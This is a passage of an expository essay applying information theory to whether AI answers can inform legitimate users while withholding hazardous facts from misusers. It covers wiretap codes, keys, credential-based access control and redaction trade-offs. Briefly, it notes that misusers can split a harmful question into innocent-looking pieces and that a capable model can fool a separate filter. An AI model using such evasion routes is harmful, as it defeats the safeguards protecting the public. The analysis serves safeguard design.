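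Yang and colleagues also show how to trade reliability for secrecy. With some probability, the sender transmits the codeword for a random message instead of the real one. Halving the leakage this way means that about half of the messages may arrive wrong. An AI system that occasionally gave false answers to mislead misusers would probably face a similar problem.

An answer of a few hundred words is long enough for these rates to be useful. The simplest theorems also assume fresh, independent noise on each use, and this is the greater difficulty. In the parity scheme, the eavesdropper was wrong 49.65% of the time because each of the 20 bits flipped independently. If all 20 flipped together 11% of the time and none flipped otherwise, the number of flips would always be even (0 or 20), and he would read the secret correctly every time.

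Hänggi and colleagues note that errors in real channels often come in bursts or depend on the weather. Their proof covers some channels with memory, as long as the noise over a long transmission is still close to its average. A reader's misunderstandings also come in bursts, but of a different kind. Someone who doesn't know what an enzyme is will misread every sentence that depends on the word, and can correct all of those misreadings by looking it up in a dictionary.

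### Misusers who ask, and mistaken identity

Liang and colleagues distinguish passive attackers, who listen to a transmission without changing it, from active ones, and focus on the passive kind. Someone misusing a chatbot often asks the question themselves, so they choose the subject, receive the answer directly, and can base the next question on the last reply.

The arbitrarily varying channel includes an active adversary who jams the signal, but the eavesdropper is a separate adversary who only listens. Boche and colleagues leave open the case in which one adversary does both, since he could adjust his interference to what he had already heard. Solving that case would still assume a separate recipient for whom the sender intends the message.

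The sender must also know which receiver is the intended recipient. Suppose one of two receivers always gets the better signal, as in Wyner's model, but the sender can't tell whether that receiver is the recipient or the eavesdropper. A compound channel represents this as a list of possible cases, and the same code must work for all of them. In one case the eavesdropper has the better channel and the secrecy capacity is zero, so the secrecy capacity of the compound channel is also zero.

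A user who lies about her reasons, as the woman with the difficult coworker might, is both the intended recipient and the misuser, so no code can give her an answer while hiding it from her. Screening users supplies information from outside the wiretap model about who is likely to misuse an answer, and the secrecy is then only as reliable as the screening.

### Can ignorance play the part of noise?

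An expert usually understands more of a technical answer than a novice does, so an answer might inform a qualified researcher while leaving an amateur misuser confused. The wiretap channel doesn't apply here, because both readers receive the same text and the novice's ignorance is not channel noise. The difference comes from what they knew before reading, and a related theory, secure source coding, deals with this kind of side information.

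Gündüz, Erkip and Poor (2008), in *Secure Lossless Compression with Side Information*, consider a sender who has a document D and describes it over a noiseless public link. The recipient has background knowledge B₁, the eavesdropper has background knowledge B₂, and the recipient must be able to reconstruct the whole document. If B₁ is less noisy than B₂, in the same sense as for channels, the greatest uncertainty about D that the sender can leave the eavesdropper with is

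I(D;B₁) − I(D;B₂) per symbol.

This is the same subtraction as in the wiretap model, but with prior knowledge in place of received signals. If the recipient knows nothing beforehand, there is no secrecy.

Suppose the document consists of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. The recipient is an expert who lacks 200 of them, and the eavesdropper is a novice who lacks 500. The sender doesn't know which facts each of them lacks. It can publish slightly more than 200 parities, each stating whether the number of "yes" facts in a random selection is even or odd. This gives the recipient enough equations to solve for her 200 unknowns. The eavesdropper has about 200 equations for 500 unknowns, so he remains uncertain by about 300 bits, which is the 0.3 bits per fact that the formula allows. He also learns almost nothing about any particular fact. The facts that the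 recipient knows and the eavesdropper lacks work like a secret key.

Now suppose the sender knows which 200 facts the recipient lacks and states them. Gündüz and colleagues, who take the example from earlier work by Prabhakaran and Ramchandran, show that this leaves the eavesdropper with the most uncertainty about the whole document, 400 bits. Yet he has read every fact the recipient wanted. The 400 facts he still lacks are ones she already knew, which the sender left out. Measured over the whole document, secrecy can therefore be high even when all the new information is exposed.

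If the misuser is the expert, the advantage reverses. Suppose the recipient is a student who lacks 500 facts and the eavesdropper lacks 200. The student needs about 500 parities, but the eavesdropper can work out everything from little more than 200. Gündüz and colleagues state without proof that no scheme does better when the recipient's background is a degraded version of the eavesdropper's and the sender knows neither person's background. If the sender knows what the student lacks and states only that, the eavesdropper remains uncertain about 100 facts but still learns everything the student does. An answer written for a beginner has to explain more, and a skilled misuser can follow all of it.

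When the recipient is an expert and the misuser is a novice, the novice's ignorance offers some protection. A patient who reads "Same dose as last time, but with food" knows exactly what to do, while a stranger learns very little. But the theorem treats the eavesdropper's background as fixed, whereas a novice can look up the terms in a technical answer or ask another chatbot to explain it. To rely on the novice's ignorance, a developer would need to know that he still wouldn't understand the answer after taking those steps.

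People's knowledge also differs in kind. Villard and Piantanida (2010), in *Secure Lossy Source Coding with Side Information at the Decoders*, study a recipient who knows some facts for certain and an eavesdropper who has an unreliable guess about every fact. Suppose the recipient knows 40% of the facts, which gives her 0.40 bits per fact, and the eavesdropper's guesses are right 89% of the time, which gives him about 0.50. He knows more overall, but the sender can still keep a little from him. The sender first publishes a rough copy of the document with about 2% of the facts wrong, then a description that lets the recipient correct it. By their formula, the eavesdropper remains uncertain by about 0.011 bits per fact, or 11 bits for the whole document.

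Villard and Piantanida also allow the recipient to accept an imperfect copy, which makes some secrecy possible even against a better-informed eavesdropper. The eavesdropper can decode all of V, the description that the sender releases, so his remaining uncertainty, H(D|V,B₂), comes only from what the sender left out. If neither reader has any background and the recipient accepts a copy with 11% of the entries wrong, both remain uncertain by about 0.50 bits per fact, because the sender withheld that information from both.

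| Assumption | Does an AI answer meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient gets a better signal | Only while encryption or access control keeps others out | For an exact copy, the secrecy capacity is zero |
| The sender can bound the eavesdropper's channel | Not for later readers | The sender must plan for the best-placed eavesdropper, who may have an exact copy |
| The sender may transmit random codewords | Wording can vary, but the text must make sense | Varied wording hides nothing, and cost limits do not capture readability |
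| The sender uses the channel many times, with fresh noise | The text is long enough, but misunderstandings are not independent | Short messages lose part of the rate, and linked errors can expose the secret |
| The eavesdropper only listens | Not when the misuser asks the questions | The case of one adversary who both acts and listens is unsolved |
| The sender knows who is who | Only as well as screening works | If the roles may be exchanged, the secrecy capacity is zero |
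| The recipient knows more beforehand, if ignorance is to replace noise | Sometimes, with an expert recipient and a novice misuser | Shared knowledge can act as a key, but a skilled misuser learns all that the recipient does |

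## What can be hidden from a misuser who reads the same answer?

If two people receive the same text and bring the same knowledge to it, anything one of them works out, the other can work out by the same steps. A short proof turns this into a limit on every possible code. Let M be a message of nR equally likely bits, sent over n uses of the channel, and suppose the recipient gets it wrong with probability at most ε. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking errors to uncertainty, says that she has little uncertainty left:

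H(M|Y) ≤ 1 + εnR.

The eavesdropper's signal Z is the same as her signal Y, so

I(M;Z) = I(M;Y) = H(M) − H(M|Y) ≥ nR − 1 − εnR.

If the eavesdropper decodes a 1,000-bit message with a 1% chance of error, she learns at least 1,000 − 1 − 10 = 989 bits. Dividing the bound by the number of symbols, n, shows that the leakage per symbol can shrink to zero only if the rate R does too. The secrecy capacity is therefore zero, even under weak secrecy. Sreekumar and colleagues start from the same inequality to prove the upper limit for wiretap channels in general.

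This argument doesn't require the two signals to be identical. Two radio listeners with equally good receivers hear different errors, but each signal depends on the message with the same probabilities, so I(M;Z) still equals I(M;Y).

### An eavesdropper with the better channel

The secrecy capacity is also zero when the eavesdropper's channel is less noisy than the recipient's, which means that I(V;Z) is at least I(V;Y) for every V. Whatever the sender encodes, the eavesdropper then learns at least as much of it as the recipient. The difference in Csiszár and Körner's formula is therefore never positive, and its maximum is zero, reached when V carries no information. Lai, El Gamal and Poor (2008), in *Authentication over Noisy Channels*, point out that the capacity is positive in all other cases, so secrecy is then possible without a key.

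In an earlier example, the recipient received every bit, but 11% were flipped, while the eavesdropper lost 45% of the bits and read the rest perfectly. The sender could still communicate secretly at a very low rate. If the eavesdropper loses only 22% of the bits, he can guess each missing one by tossing a coin. Half of his guesses will be wrong, so his error rate is also 11%, and he can decode the signal as the recipient does.

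If the eavesdropper loses between 22% and 39% of the bits, he can no longer imitate the intended receiver's signal, but the secrecy capacity is still zero. A channel that loses a fraction e of the bits passes on a fraction 1 − e of the information that X carries about V. A channel that flips bits with probability p passes on at most (1 − 2p)² of that information, which is about 61% for her channel, where p = 0.11. An eavesdropper who receives at least 61% of the bits therefore learns at least as much about V as she does, which makes his channel "less noisy" than hers.

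One interpretation of these results for AI answers is that no wording of a public answer can inform an honest reader without also informing a misuser who reads the same text and has the same knowledge. This applies to hints and allusions too. For example, "Use the solvent from last week" informs only readers who know which solvent that was, including any misuser who knows.

A company could invent a convention, such as making every third sentence of a technical answer false, and explain it only to approved customers. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, assumed that the enemy knows the system, because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually", but doesn't know which of many possible keys was chosen. A convention that never changes is a system with only one key, and Shannon observed that such a system has no secrecy.

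### What a key can hide

The sender can also restore secrecy by giving the recipient something the eavesdropper lacks, such as a key, instead of changing what the answer contains. For perfect secrecy, the key needs at least as much entropy as the message. Besides the entropy argument given earlier, Shannon gave a proof that relies only on counting keys.

Suppose there are five possible messages. Any one key must turn them into five different encrypted texts, or the recipient couldn't tell them apart. Perfect secrecy requires that each message could have produced each of these texts, so each message needs five different keys, one for each text. Five keys are enough, because the sender can number the messages from 1 to 5, pick a random number from 1 to 5 as the key, and add the two, going back to 1 after 5.

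A shorter key hides less. The Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon calculated how probable each possible reading would be to an interceptor who saw more and more of an encrypted passage beginning "creas", from the middle of "increases". The correct reading had a probability of about 3% after one letter, 11% after three and 37% after four. After five letters, no other reading was left.

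A sender can also combine a key with the noise in a channel. Schaefer, Khisti and Poor (2017), in *Secure Broadcasting Using Independent Secret Keys*, review the formulas for a key that supplies R_K bits per use of the channel. When the eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of the recipient's signal,

secrecy capacity = max min{I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) + R_K, I(X;Y)},

where the maximum is over the ways of choosing X. With error rates of 5% for the recipient and 11% for the eavesdropper, the secrecy capacity without a key was 0.21. A key that supplies 0.30 bits per bit sent raises it to 0.51. With 0.50 key bits it reaches 0.71, the full capacity of the recipient's channel, and more key brings no further gain. The key bits take over the work of the random bits that confuse the eavesdropper, and because the recipient already knows them, they use up none of her capacity.

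When the eavesdropper has the best signal and the recipient gets a noisier copy of it, the noise no longer helps, and the formula becomes

secrecy capacity = max min{R_K, I(X;Y)}.

A one-time pad achieves this rate, and the formula shows that no scheme can exceed it. As in the two-coin example, the sender combines each message bit with a fresh key bit, then protects the encrypted bits with an ordinary error-correcting code. Even an eavesdropper who recovers the encrypted bits perfectly learns nothing about the message.

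If everyone receives an exact copy, as with digital text, the limit is the smaller of R_K and H(X), and every secret bit uses up one bit of key. Schaefer and colleagues prove that when two recipients hold separate keys and everyone receives the same signal, the best rate for a message to both is half the ordinary capacity, because the sender has to transmit it once under each key.

### Agreeing on a key in public

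The sender and the recipient may have no safe way to exchange a key beforehand. Maurer (1993), in *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information*, asked whether they can create a key while an enemy hears everything they say. At the start, the sender knows X, the recipient knows Y, and the enemy knows Z. These could be three noisy recordings of the same random signal.

Public discussion can help even when the eavesdropper has the better channel. Suppose the sender transmits 1,000 random bits. The recipient gets 11% of them wrong and the eavesdropper only 5%, with independent errors. The sender could not communicate secretly over these channels without a key or a reply from the recipient. But the recipient can choose new bits and announce whether each one matches the bit she received in that position.

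The sender knows the original bits, so he can work out her new bits correctly except where she misheard, which is 11% of the time. The eavesdropper has to rely on his own copy. He goes wrong whenever exactly one of the two listeners misheard, and the probability of that is

0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.05 = 0.149.

The eavesdropper now has more errors than the person the new bits are meant for. If the recipient arranges her bits as a wiretap code, the two can agree on a secret key at a rate of

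h(0.149) − h(0.11) ≈ 0.607 − 0.500 = 0.107,

or about 107 bits of key from the 1,000 transmitted.

There is a limit to what such discussions can achieve. The rate at which they produce a key cannot exceed

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z),

the information that X and Y give about each other to someone who already knows Z. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) credits this bound to Maurer and, independently, to Ahlswede and Csiszár. In the example it equals 0.107, so no other discussion would yield more. If the eavesdropper knows everything the recipient knows, Y adds nothing to Z, the two entropies are equal, and the bound is zero. The same happens in the example if the eavesdropper receives all 1,000 bits correctly. Discussion can turn a small initial advantage into a key, but it cannot create the advantage.

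A positive upper bound doesn't guarantee a key. Suppose the sender and the recipient each toss a coin in private, and the eavesdropper knows only whether the coins match. I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, because anyone who knows whether the coins match can infer one from the other. But the sender and the recipient don't know whether they match, and two unrelated coins give them nothing in common from which to make a key. If the eavesdropper announced whether the coins matched, each of them could work out the other's coin, and they would share 1 secret bit. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key* interprets the bound as the rate the two could reach if the eavesdropper broadcast her information. The exact rate is still unknown for some simple cases. *On the Source Model Key Agreement Problem* (2025) considers related coins. It proves that a newer upper bound equals I(X;Y) for them and conjectures that the sender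 and the recipient can't reach even that rate through any public discussion.

Strangers on the internet agree on keys in public every day, but their methods are secure only against people with limited computing power. Both kinds of key agreement also need authenticated messages, because otherwise an enemy could pretend to be the recipient and end up sharing the key.

Protection against impostors also uses up key. Lai and colleagues review the case of an attacker on a noiseless connection who either sends a forged message before the real one or intercepts the real one and alters it. The attacker's chance of success is at least 2^(−H(K)/2), because protecting against each attack takes half of the key. With a 40-bit key, that is about one in a million. They prove that over a noisy channel the whole key can be used against both attacks, which lowers the chance to 2^(−H(K)), or about one in a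 trillion.

### Credentials in place of keys

An AI company can create a difference between readers by checking who they are and sending the answer only to those it approves, over an encrypted connection. Verified credentials and private delivery then serve as a key. This is a loose interpretation, because a key scrambles the message, while the company uses a credential only to decide whether to send it. Someone who steals a password gets the answer in plain text, just as someone who steals a key can decrypt it.

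In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a system of this kind. Whether a request is harmful often depends on who is asking and why, but existing filters infer this context from the request, which the user writes. A user can easily supply an innocent reason, as the woman who said she suspected a coworker did. Wybitul would get the context from outside the conversation, through an identity check or proof that the user works at a recognised institution.

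When the model produces an answer, a classifier assigns it to a risk category such as advanced virology. The system then compares the category's published requirements with the user's credentials. Harmless answers need no verification, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone, so the credentials matter only for the answers in between.

Wybitul suggests starting with only two levels of access. Everyday questions and general programming would stay open to all. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisational email address and confirmation from the institution's authorised representative. An unverified user whose answer clearly falls in a restricted category would get a refusal explaining which verification to obtain. In borderline cases the model would keep answering, and the system would log the exchange and review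 it afterwards. Verified users would get their answers without interruption, but the system would keep a record for audits.

Wybitul also suggests a way to build the classifier into the model. During training, a small module would learn only from examples in one risk category, and the model would learn to switch that module on when it needs the knowledge. Switching it on would trigger the credential check. Separate filters are often smaller systems that a capable model can fool, and this design would avoid that mismatch in capability. Researchers have used the training method in smaller models, but Wybitul calls this design theoretical and reports no experiments with it.

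The proposal is meant to stop people from breaking a harmful question into technical ones that look harmless, but it works only if the classifier puts the pieces in a restricted category. Someone without credentials could still get answers to any pieces that pass as everyday questions and combine them. A refusal also reveals that the answer would have contained restricted material. Wybitul acknowledges that the proposal could mean less privacy, unequal access, and trouble for legitimate users when the classifier is wrong. For instance, a biologist with no institution could not pass the suggested check.

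Anthropic released one model in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use. This arrangement is coarser than Wybitul's system because it restricts a whole form of the model, while Wybitul's system would check each answer against the credentials of the person asking.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptographic weaknesses that their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had to decide who should see the details. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new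 attacks on widely used cryptography.

Everyone else got only the public warning. Useful information was relatively easy to separate from dangerous information in this case, because a bank needs to know that it should replace its cryptography soon, and it can do so without knowing how to break the old kind.

Potential attackers still learned from the statement that weaknesses exist, and that they need not look for the same ones in the post-quantum standards. Exact timelines might also have shown how much effort the discoveries took.

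Withholding the details made the warning harder to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week before the joint statement. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses mentioned in the joint statement. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts had trouble telling how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a reader that a claim is true without revealing why, but the companies did not publish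 one.

Restricted access protects the findings only from people who would otherwise have learned them from the companies. The data processing inequality limits what anyone can extract from a released answer, but it doesn't prevent someone from discovering the same weakness independently. Two companies had made discoveries of this kind within months. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

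Secrecy can provide time here to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

### When the trusted reader passes it on

None of the theorems in this section prevents the recipient from forwarding a message once she has decrypted it. No code can prevent this, because a code that lets her read the message also lets her copy it. Similarly, credentials can establish that someone works at a virology institute, but not what she intends to do with an answer or what she will want next year.

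The argument for access control is that it lowers the risk. Wybitul cites the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each user only the access they need, and would log what verified users receive. The log would record who received an answer, though not whether they forwarded it. The company could also vary the wording for each customer. This would hide nothing from a reader, but it might reveal whose copy leaked, unless the leaker rewrote the text first.

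The number of readers matters a great deal. Suppose each approved reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a particular finding, independently of the others. With 100 readers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If the fear of being identified cuts each reader's chance of leaking to 1 in 5,000, the chance that anyone leaks falls to about 2%. With 10,000 readers, that chance would be about 86% even at the lower rate, and at 1 in 1,000 a leak would be almost certain. A company can therefore share the details of an attack with a few dozen cryptographers and have some confidence that they will stay secret, but it cannot expect that of an answer it gives to every verified biologist.

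## Can the dangerous part be removed while the useful part stays?

Codes, keys and credentials control who can read an answer, but when a misuser reads the same text as everyone else, the sender's only defense is to change the content. The sender wants an answer A that contains a lot of information about the useful fact W and little about the dangerous fact S. An editor, either a person or a program, turns W into A using a rule that readers are assumed to know.

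*Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with Wyner's problem. A wiretap code hides a message only from wiretappers, whereas here the private part must stay hidden from everyone, including the intended receiver, but the sender doesn't have to hide anything else. Most of this research concerns personal data, so applying it to dangerous knowledge is an interpretation. For example, S might be someone's political views and W the film ratings she shares to get recommendations.

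### From Yamamoto to the privacy funnel

Yamamoto (1983), in *A source coding problem for sources with additional outputs to keep secret*, considered a source that produces two related quantities. The receiver must reproduce one within a set error tolerance, while the other stays as secret as possible from the receiver or wiretappers. *Lossless Secure Source Coding* (2015) attributes the conflict between these goals to the correlation between the two quantities, since a more accurate copy of one tends to reveal more about the other.

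Yamamoto's theorem covers long sequences of independent pairs (S,W). As Shinohara and Yagi (2021), in *Unified Expression of Utility-Privacy Trade-off in Privacy-Constrained Source Coding*, restate it, the greatest uncertainty about S that the sender can preserve is

max H(S|A) per pair,

where A is the receiver's imperfect copy of W. The maximum is over all ways of making the copy that keep the average error within the tolerance.

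*Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, 2012) is a later approach that measures the leakage from a single release by what an adversary gains from reading it. She assigns a probability to each possible value of S and receives a penalty of −log₂ q, where q is the probability she gave the true value. The penalty is 1 bit if q is 50% and 0.15 bits if q is 90%. If she predicts as well as she can, her average penalty is H(S) before she reads the answer and H(S|A) afterwards. The leakage, I(S;A), is therefore the average amount by which reading the answer reduces her penalty. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz also proved that finding the rule with the least leakage, within a limit on the average error, is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently.

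Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, measured usefulness in bits as well. Their privacy funnel is the problem

minimise I(S;A) over all rules p(a|w) for which I(W;A) ≥ R.

Here p(a|w) is the probability that the editor releases a when the useful fact is w, so the rule may be random. The editor uses only W. Asoodeh and colleagues study the reverse problem, maximizing I(W;A) while keeping I(S;A) at most ε.

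The privacy funnel is not convex, because a mixture of two acceptable rules may be unacceptable. Suppose W is a fair bit. Releasing W gives 1 useful bit, and so does always releasing its opposite, because the reader knows the rule and can reverse it. But if the editor secretly tosses a coin to choose between these rules, the reader learns nothing. Makhdoumi and colleagues therefore proposed a step-by-step method. It starts by releasing W unchanged, then repeatedly merges two possible answers into one, choosing the pair whose merger reduces leakage most while keeping at least R useful bits. The method may miss the best rule overall.

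### Redaction

The easiest case is when the dangerous fact is a separate part of the useful information. Suppose W consists of two independent fair bits and S is the first. Releasing only the second gives 1 useful bit and leaks nothing about S.

The merging method can find this rule. It starts with four possible answers, 00, 01, 10 and 11, which give 2 useful bits and leak 1 bit. Merging 00 with 10 lowers these figures to 1.5 and 0.5. Merging 01 with 11 then lowers them to 1 and 0, and the answer now states only the second bit. The method could just as well merge 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. The answer would then state whether the two bits match, which also gives 1 useful bit and leaks nothing about the first. The two releases are equally good as measured by I(W;A), although most people would rather be told a fact than whether two facts match.

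A report is like the two bits if its dangerous paragraph can be cut without affecting the rest. Cutting is harder when the useful fact is a single choice. Suppose a recipe uses one of three equally likely ingredients, and the dangerous fact is whether it uses the third. If the editor names the ingredient when it is the first or second and stays silent otherwise, silence reveals that it is the third. To prevent this, the editor can name the first or second at random when the recipe uses the third. The probability that the recipe uses the third then stays at one in three whichever ingredient the editor names, and the answer still carries two thirds of a bit of useful information, but a third of the answers are false.

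### A ceiling on usefulness

No rule could do better in the recipe example. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, proved that when an answer leaks at most ε bits about S,

I(W;A) ≤ H(W|S) + ε.

This holds even for an editor with access to both W and S. Asoodeh and colleagues credit earlier work by Calmon and others for the bound that applies when the editor has access only to W.

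The proof is short. The answer gives at least as much information about the pair (W,S) as about W alone, and the information about the pair splits into two parts:

I(W;A) ≤ I(W,S;A) = I(S;A) + I(W;A|S).

The leakage I(S;A) is at most ε. The last term is the information the answer gives about W to someone who already knows S, and it cannot exceed that person's uncertainty about W, H(W|S). With the two fair bits, H(W|S) is 1, so releasing the second bit gives the most information about W possible with zero leakage.

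Zamani and colleagues also give the exact amount by which a rule falls short:

I(W;A) = I(S;A) + H(W|S) − H(W|A,S) − I(S;A|W).

Usefulness can be lost in two ways. The first is H(W|A,S), the uncertainty about W that remains for someone who knows both the answer A and S. The second is I(S;A|W), the additional information A gives about S to someone who already knows W. An editor with access only to W cannot cause the second loss, because its answer contains nothing about S beyond what W contains.

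The ceiling is lowest when S completely determines W. H(W|S) is then zero, so the answer leaks at least one bit for every useful bit it gives, whatever the editor knows. The coworker's question comes close to this case, because anyone who knows which remarks hurt can also recognise them. Zamani and colleagues proved that when W completely determines S instead, as in the recipe, the best rule reaches the ceiling even if the editor has access only to W.

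### When can an editor release something and leak nothing?

In most cases neither fact determines the other. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) gives the exact condition under which an editor with access only to W can release something useful with zero leakage. The condition depends on the principal inertia components of S and W, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how the two are related.

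The components measure how well S predicts different scores, where a score assigns a number to each possible value of W. Each score is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the best prediction from S accounts for some fraction of that variance, between none and all of it. The largest component is this fraction for the score that is easiest to predict. Each later component is the fraction for the easiest score that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The smallest is the fraction for the score that S helps least to predict.

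The components can be calculated from a table with one row for each value of S, one column for each value of W, and the entries

p(s,w) / √(p(s)p(w)).

The table's singular values, a standard set of numbers in matrix algebra, consist of a 1 and the square roots of the components.

The theorem applies when S and W each have finitely many possible values. An editor who sees only W can release an A that carries information about W but none about S (I(W;A) > 0 and I(S;A) = 0) if and only if the smallest component is zero. If W has more possible values than S, the smallest component is defined as zero, because there is then always some score that S does not help predict.

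The proof also shows how to build the answer. Suppose the smallest component is zero. Then there is a score f(w) whose average is 0 for every value of S. The editor releases "yes" with probability

½ + c·f(w)

and "no" otherwise, with c small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1. Since f averages to 0 whatever S is, the chance of "yes" is ½ for every value of S, and the answer reveals nothing about it. But the chance does vary with W, so the answer reveals something about W. Conversely, suppose some answer is informative about W and independent of S. For at least one possible reply, the probability that the editor gives it depends on W. That probability minus its average is a score that S doesn't help to predict, so the smallest component must be zero.

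With the two fair bits, the score can be +1 when the second bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0. Setting c to ½ makes the editor output "yes" exactly when the second bit is 1.

The theorem also covers less obvious cases. Suppose a patient takes one of three equally likely medicines. W is the medicine she takes, and S is whether she has a certain disease. The probability that she has it is 90% if she takes the first medicine, 50% if she takes the second and 10% if she takes the third. Before anything is revealed, the probability is 50%. It stays at 50% if we learn that she takes the second medicine, and also if we learn that she doesn't, because the first and third are equally likely and 90% and 10% average to 50%. An editor can therefore announce whether she takes the second medicine. This gives about 0.92 useful bits and leaks nothing about the disease, even though taking the first or third medicine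 is strong evidence about it.

### A useful fact that usually matches the dangerous one

Now suppose W is a single fair bit that equals S 90% of the time. This is a crude model of a dual-use subject in which someone who knows the useful fact can usually guess the dangerous one. The table's entries are 0.9 where the bits match and 0.1 where they differ. Its singular values are 1 and 0.8, so the only component is 0.8² = 0.64. Because this isn't zero, an editor with access only to W can't release anything useful without leaking information about S.

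Releasing W itself gives 1 useful bit and leaks 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. Flipping W at random reduces both figures. If the editor flips it with probability 0.25, the useful information falls to

1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits.

The released bit differs from S if exactly one of two things happens, a mismatch between W and S or a flip by the editor. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30, so the leakage is

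1 − h(0.30) ≈ 0.12 bits.

Asoodeh and colleagues show that for a symmetric pair of bits like this one, the editor does best by sometimes releasing W unchanged and otherwise releasing nothing, rather than by flipping it. Releasing W 22% of the time gives 0.22 useful bits and leaks the same 0.12 bits as flipping. Each useful bit then leaks 0.53 bits, and no rule based on W alone can lower that ratio. However, this leakage is an average, which may or may not be the right measure of danger. When the editor releases W, the reader can guess S correctly 90% of the time, compared with at most 70% when she sees the flipped bit.

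The editor can leak less for each useful bit by releasing something about many such pairs together. Calmon and colleagues show that with n independent pairs, the smallest component becomes the nth power of its value for one pair. For ten pairs it is 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.01. For example, the editor could announce only whether the ten useful bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. This gives 1 useful bit and leaks about 0.008 bits about the ten dangerous ones. It works like Wyner's parity scheme, with mismatches between W and S in place of flipped bits. But readers rarely want to know the parity of ten answers. I(W;A) includes that bit in full, but the bit wouldn't help meet Yamamoto's tolerance for errors, because the parity doesn't help the reader reproduce any one of the ten facts.

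### An editor that knows the hazard

An editor with access to both W and S can avoid leakage altogether in the 90% example. It chooses among three answers:

- "W is 0", with probability 0.1
- "W is 1", with probability 0.1
- "W equals S", with probability 0.8.

When W and S differ, the editor always states W. When they are equal, it states W with probability 1/9 and otherwise says only that they are equal. Learning that W is 0 would normally suggest that S is 0 too, but with these probabilities, whenever the editor states W, it is as likely to differ from S as to equal it. A reader told "W is 0" therefore still considers S equally likely to be 0 or 1. The message "W equals S" also favours neither value of S, so the leakage is zero.

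One time in five the reader learns W exactly, and otherwise she learns nothing about it, so she gets 0.2 useful bits on average. The upper bound for zero leakage is H(W|S) = h(0.1), or 0.47 bits. Zamani and colleagues calculated the true maximum for such pairs, which is exactly 0.2 bits here, so the upper bound can't be reached.

The missing 0.27 bits are the term I(S;A|W), the information the answer would give about S to someone who already knew W. As with the announcement about two coins, side information can reveal the secret. If the editor says "W equals S" and the reader later learns W from a textbook, she knows S for certain. An editor without access to S cannot cause such a disclosure, because its answer gives a reader who knows W no further information about S.

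| What the editor releases | Does it need S? | Useful bits | Leaked bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | No | 1 | 0.53 |
| W, flipped with probability 0.25 | No | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| W 22% of the time, otherwise nothing | No | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| One of the three answers | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| W 22% of the time, otherwise one of the three answers | Yes | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Access to S also helps if the receiver needs a copy of W with a limited number of errors, as in Yamamoto's problem. Suppose a quarter of the copies may be wrong. An editor without S has to spread the errors evenly and leaks 0.12 bits. An editor with S can make all its errors in cases where W and S are equal. The copy then agrees with S only 65% of the time, and the leakage falls to 0.07 bits. If 40% of the copies may be wrong, an editor with S can reduce the leakage to zero. Shinohara and Yagi note that an encoder with access to both facts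 has to send more bits to reach its lowest leakage.

Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms*, proved that the ranking holds in general. An editor with access to both facts does at least as well as one with access only to the useful fact, W, which in turn does at least as well as one with access only to the dangerous fact, S. The last editor has to infer W from S, so everything it says about W is also information about S.

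Wang and colleagues also found that an editor with access only to W does as well as one with both S and W if the common information of S and W equals their mutual information, I(S;W). Common information, under one standard definition, is the amount of information that S and W each determine exactly. In the example with two fair bits, the first bit can be determined from either S or W, so both quantities equal 1 and access to S does not help. In the 90% example, neither bit determines anything about the other with certainty, so the common information is zero, while the mutual information is 0.53, and access to S helps. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, add that both editors reach the ceiling when the two quantities are equal.

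This suggests that vagueness is an inefficient safeguard for AI answers. A company that makes every answer about virology less precise is like the editor that flips W at random, and honest readers lose a lot for a modest gain in safety. An editor that knows which fact is dangerous can change only the parts of an answer that point to that fact and leave most of the answer intact. Anthropic's written rules about which biology content to block are a step in this direction, although they describe kinds of content and not the particular fact an answer might reveal.

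This kind of editor has drawbacks. It has to hold the dangerous facts, so someone who breaks into it can get them. Its choices also depend on those facts, which is why "W equals S" revealed S to anyone who knew W. In the 90% example, it withholds the useful fact 80% of the time, so a user with an honest question would usually get no help.

### Nobody has the probabilities

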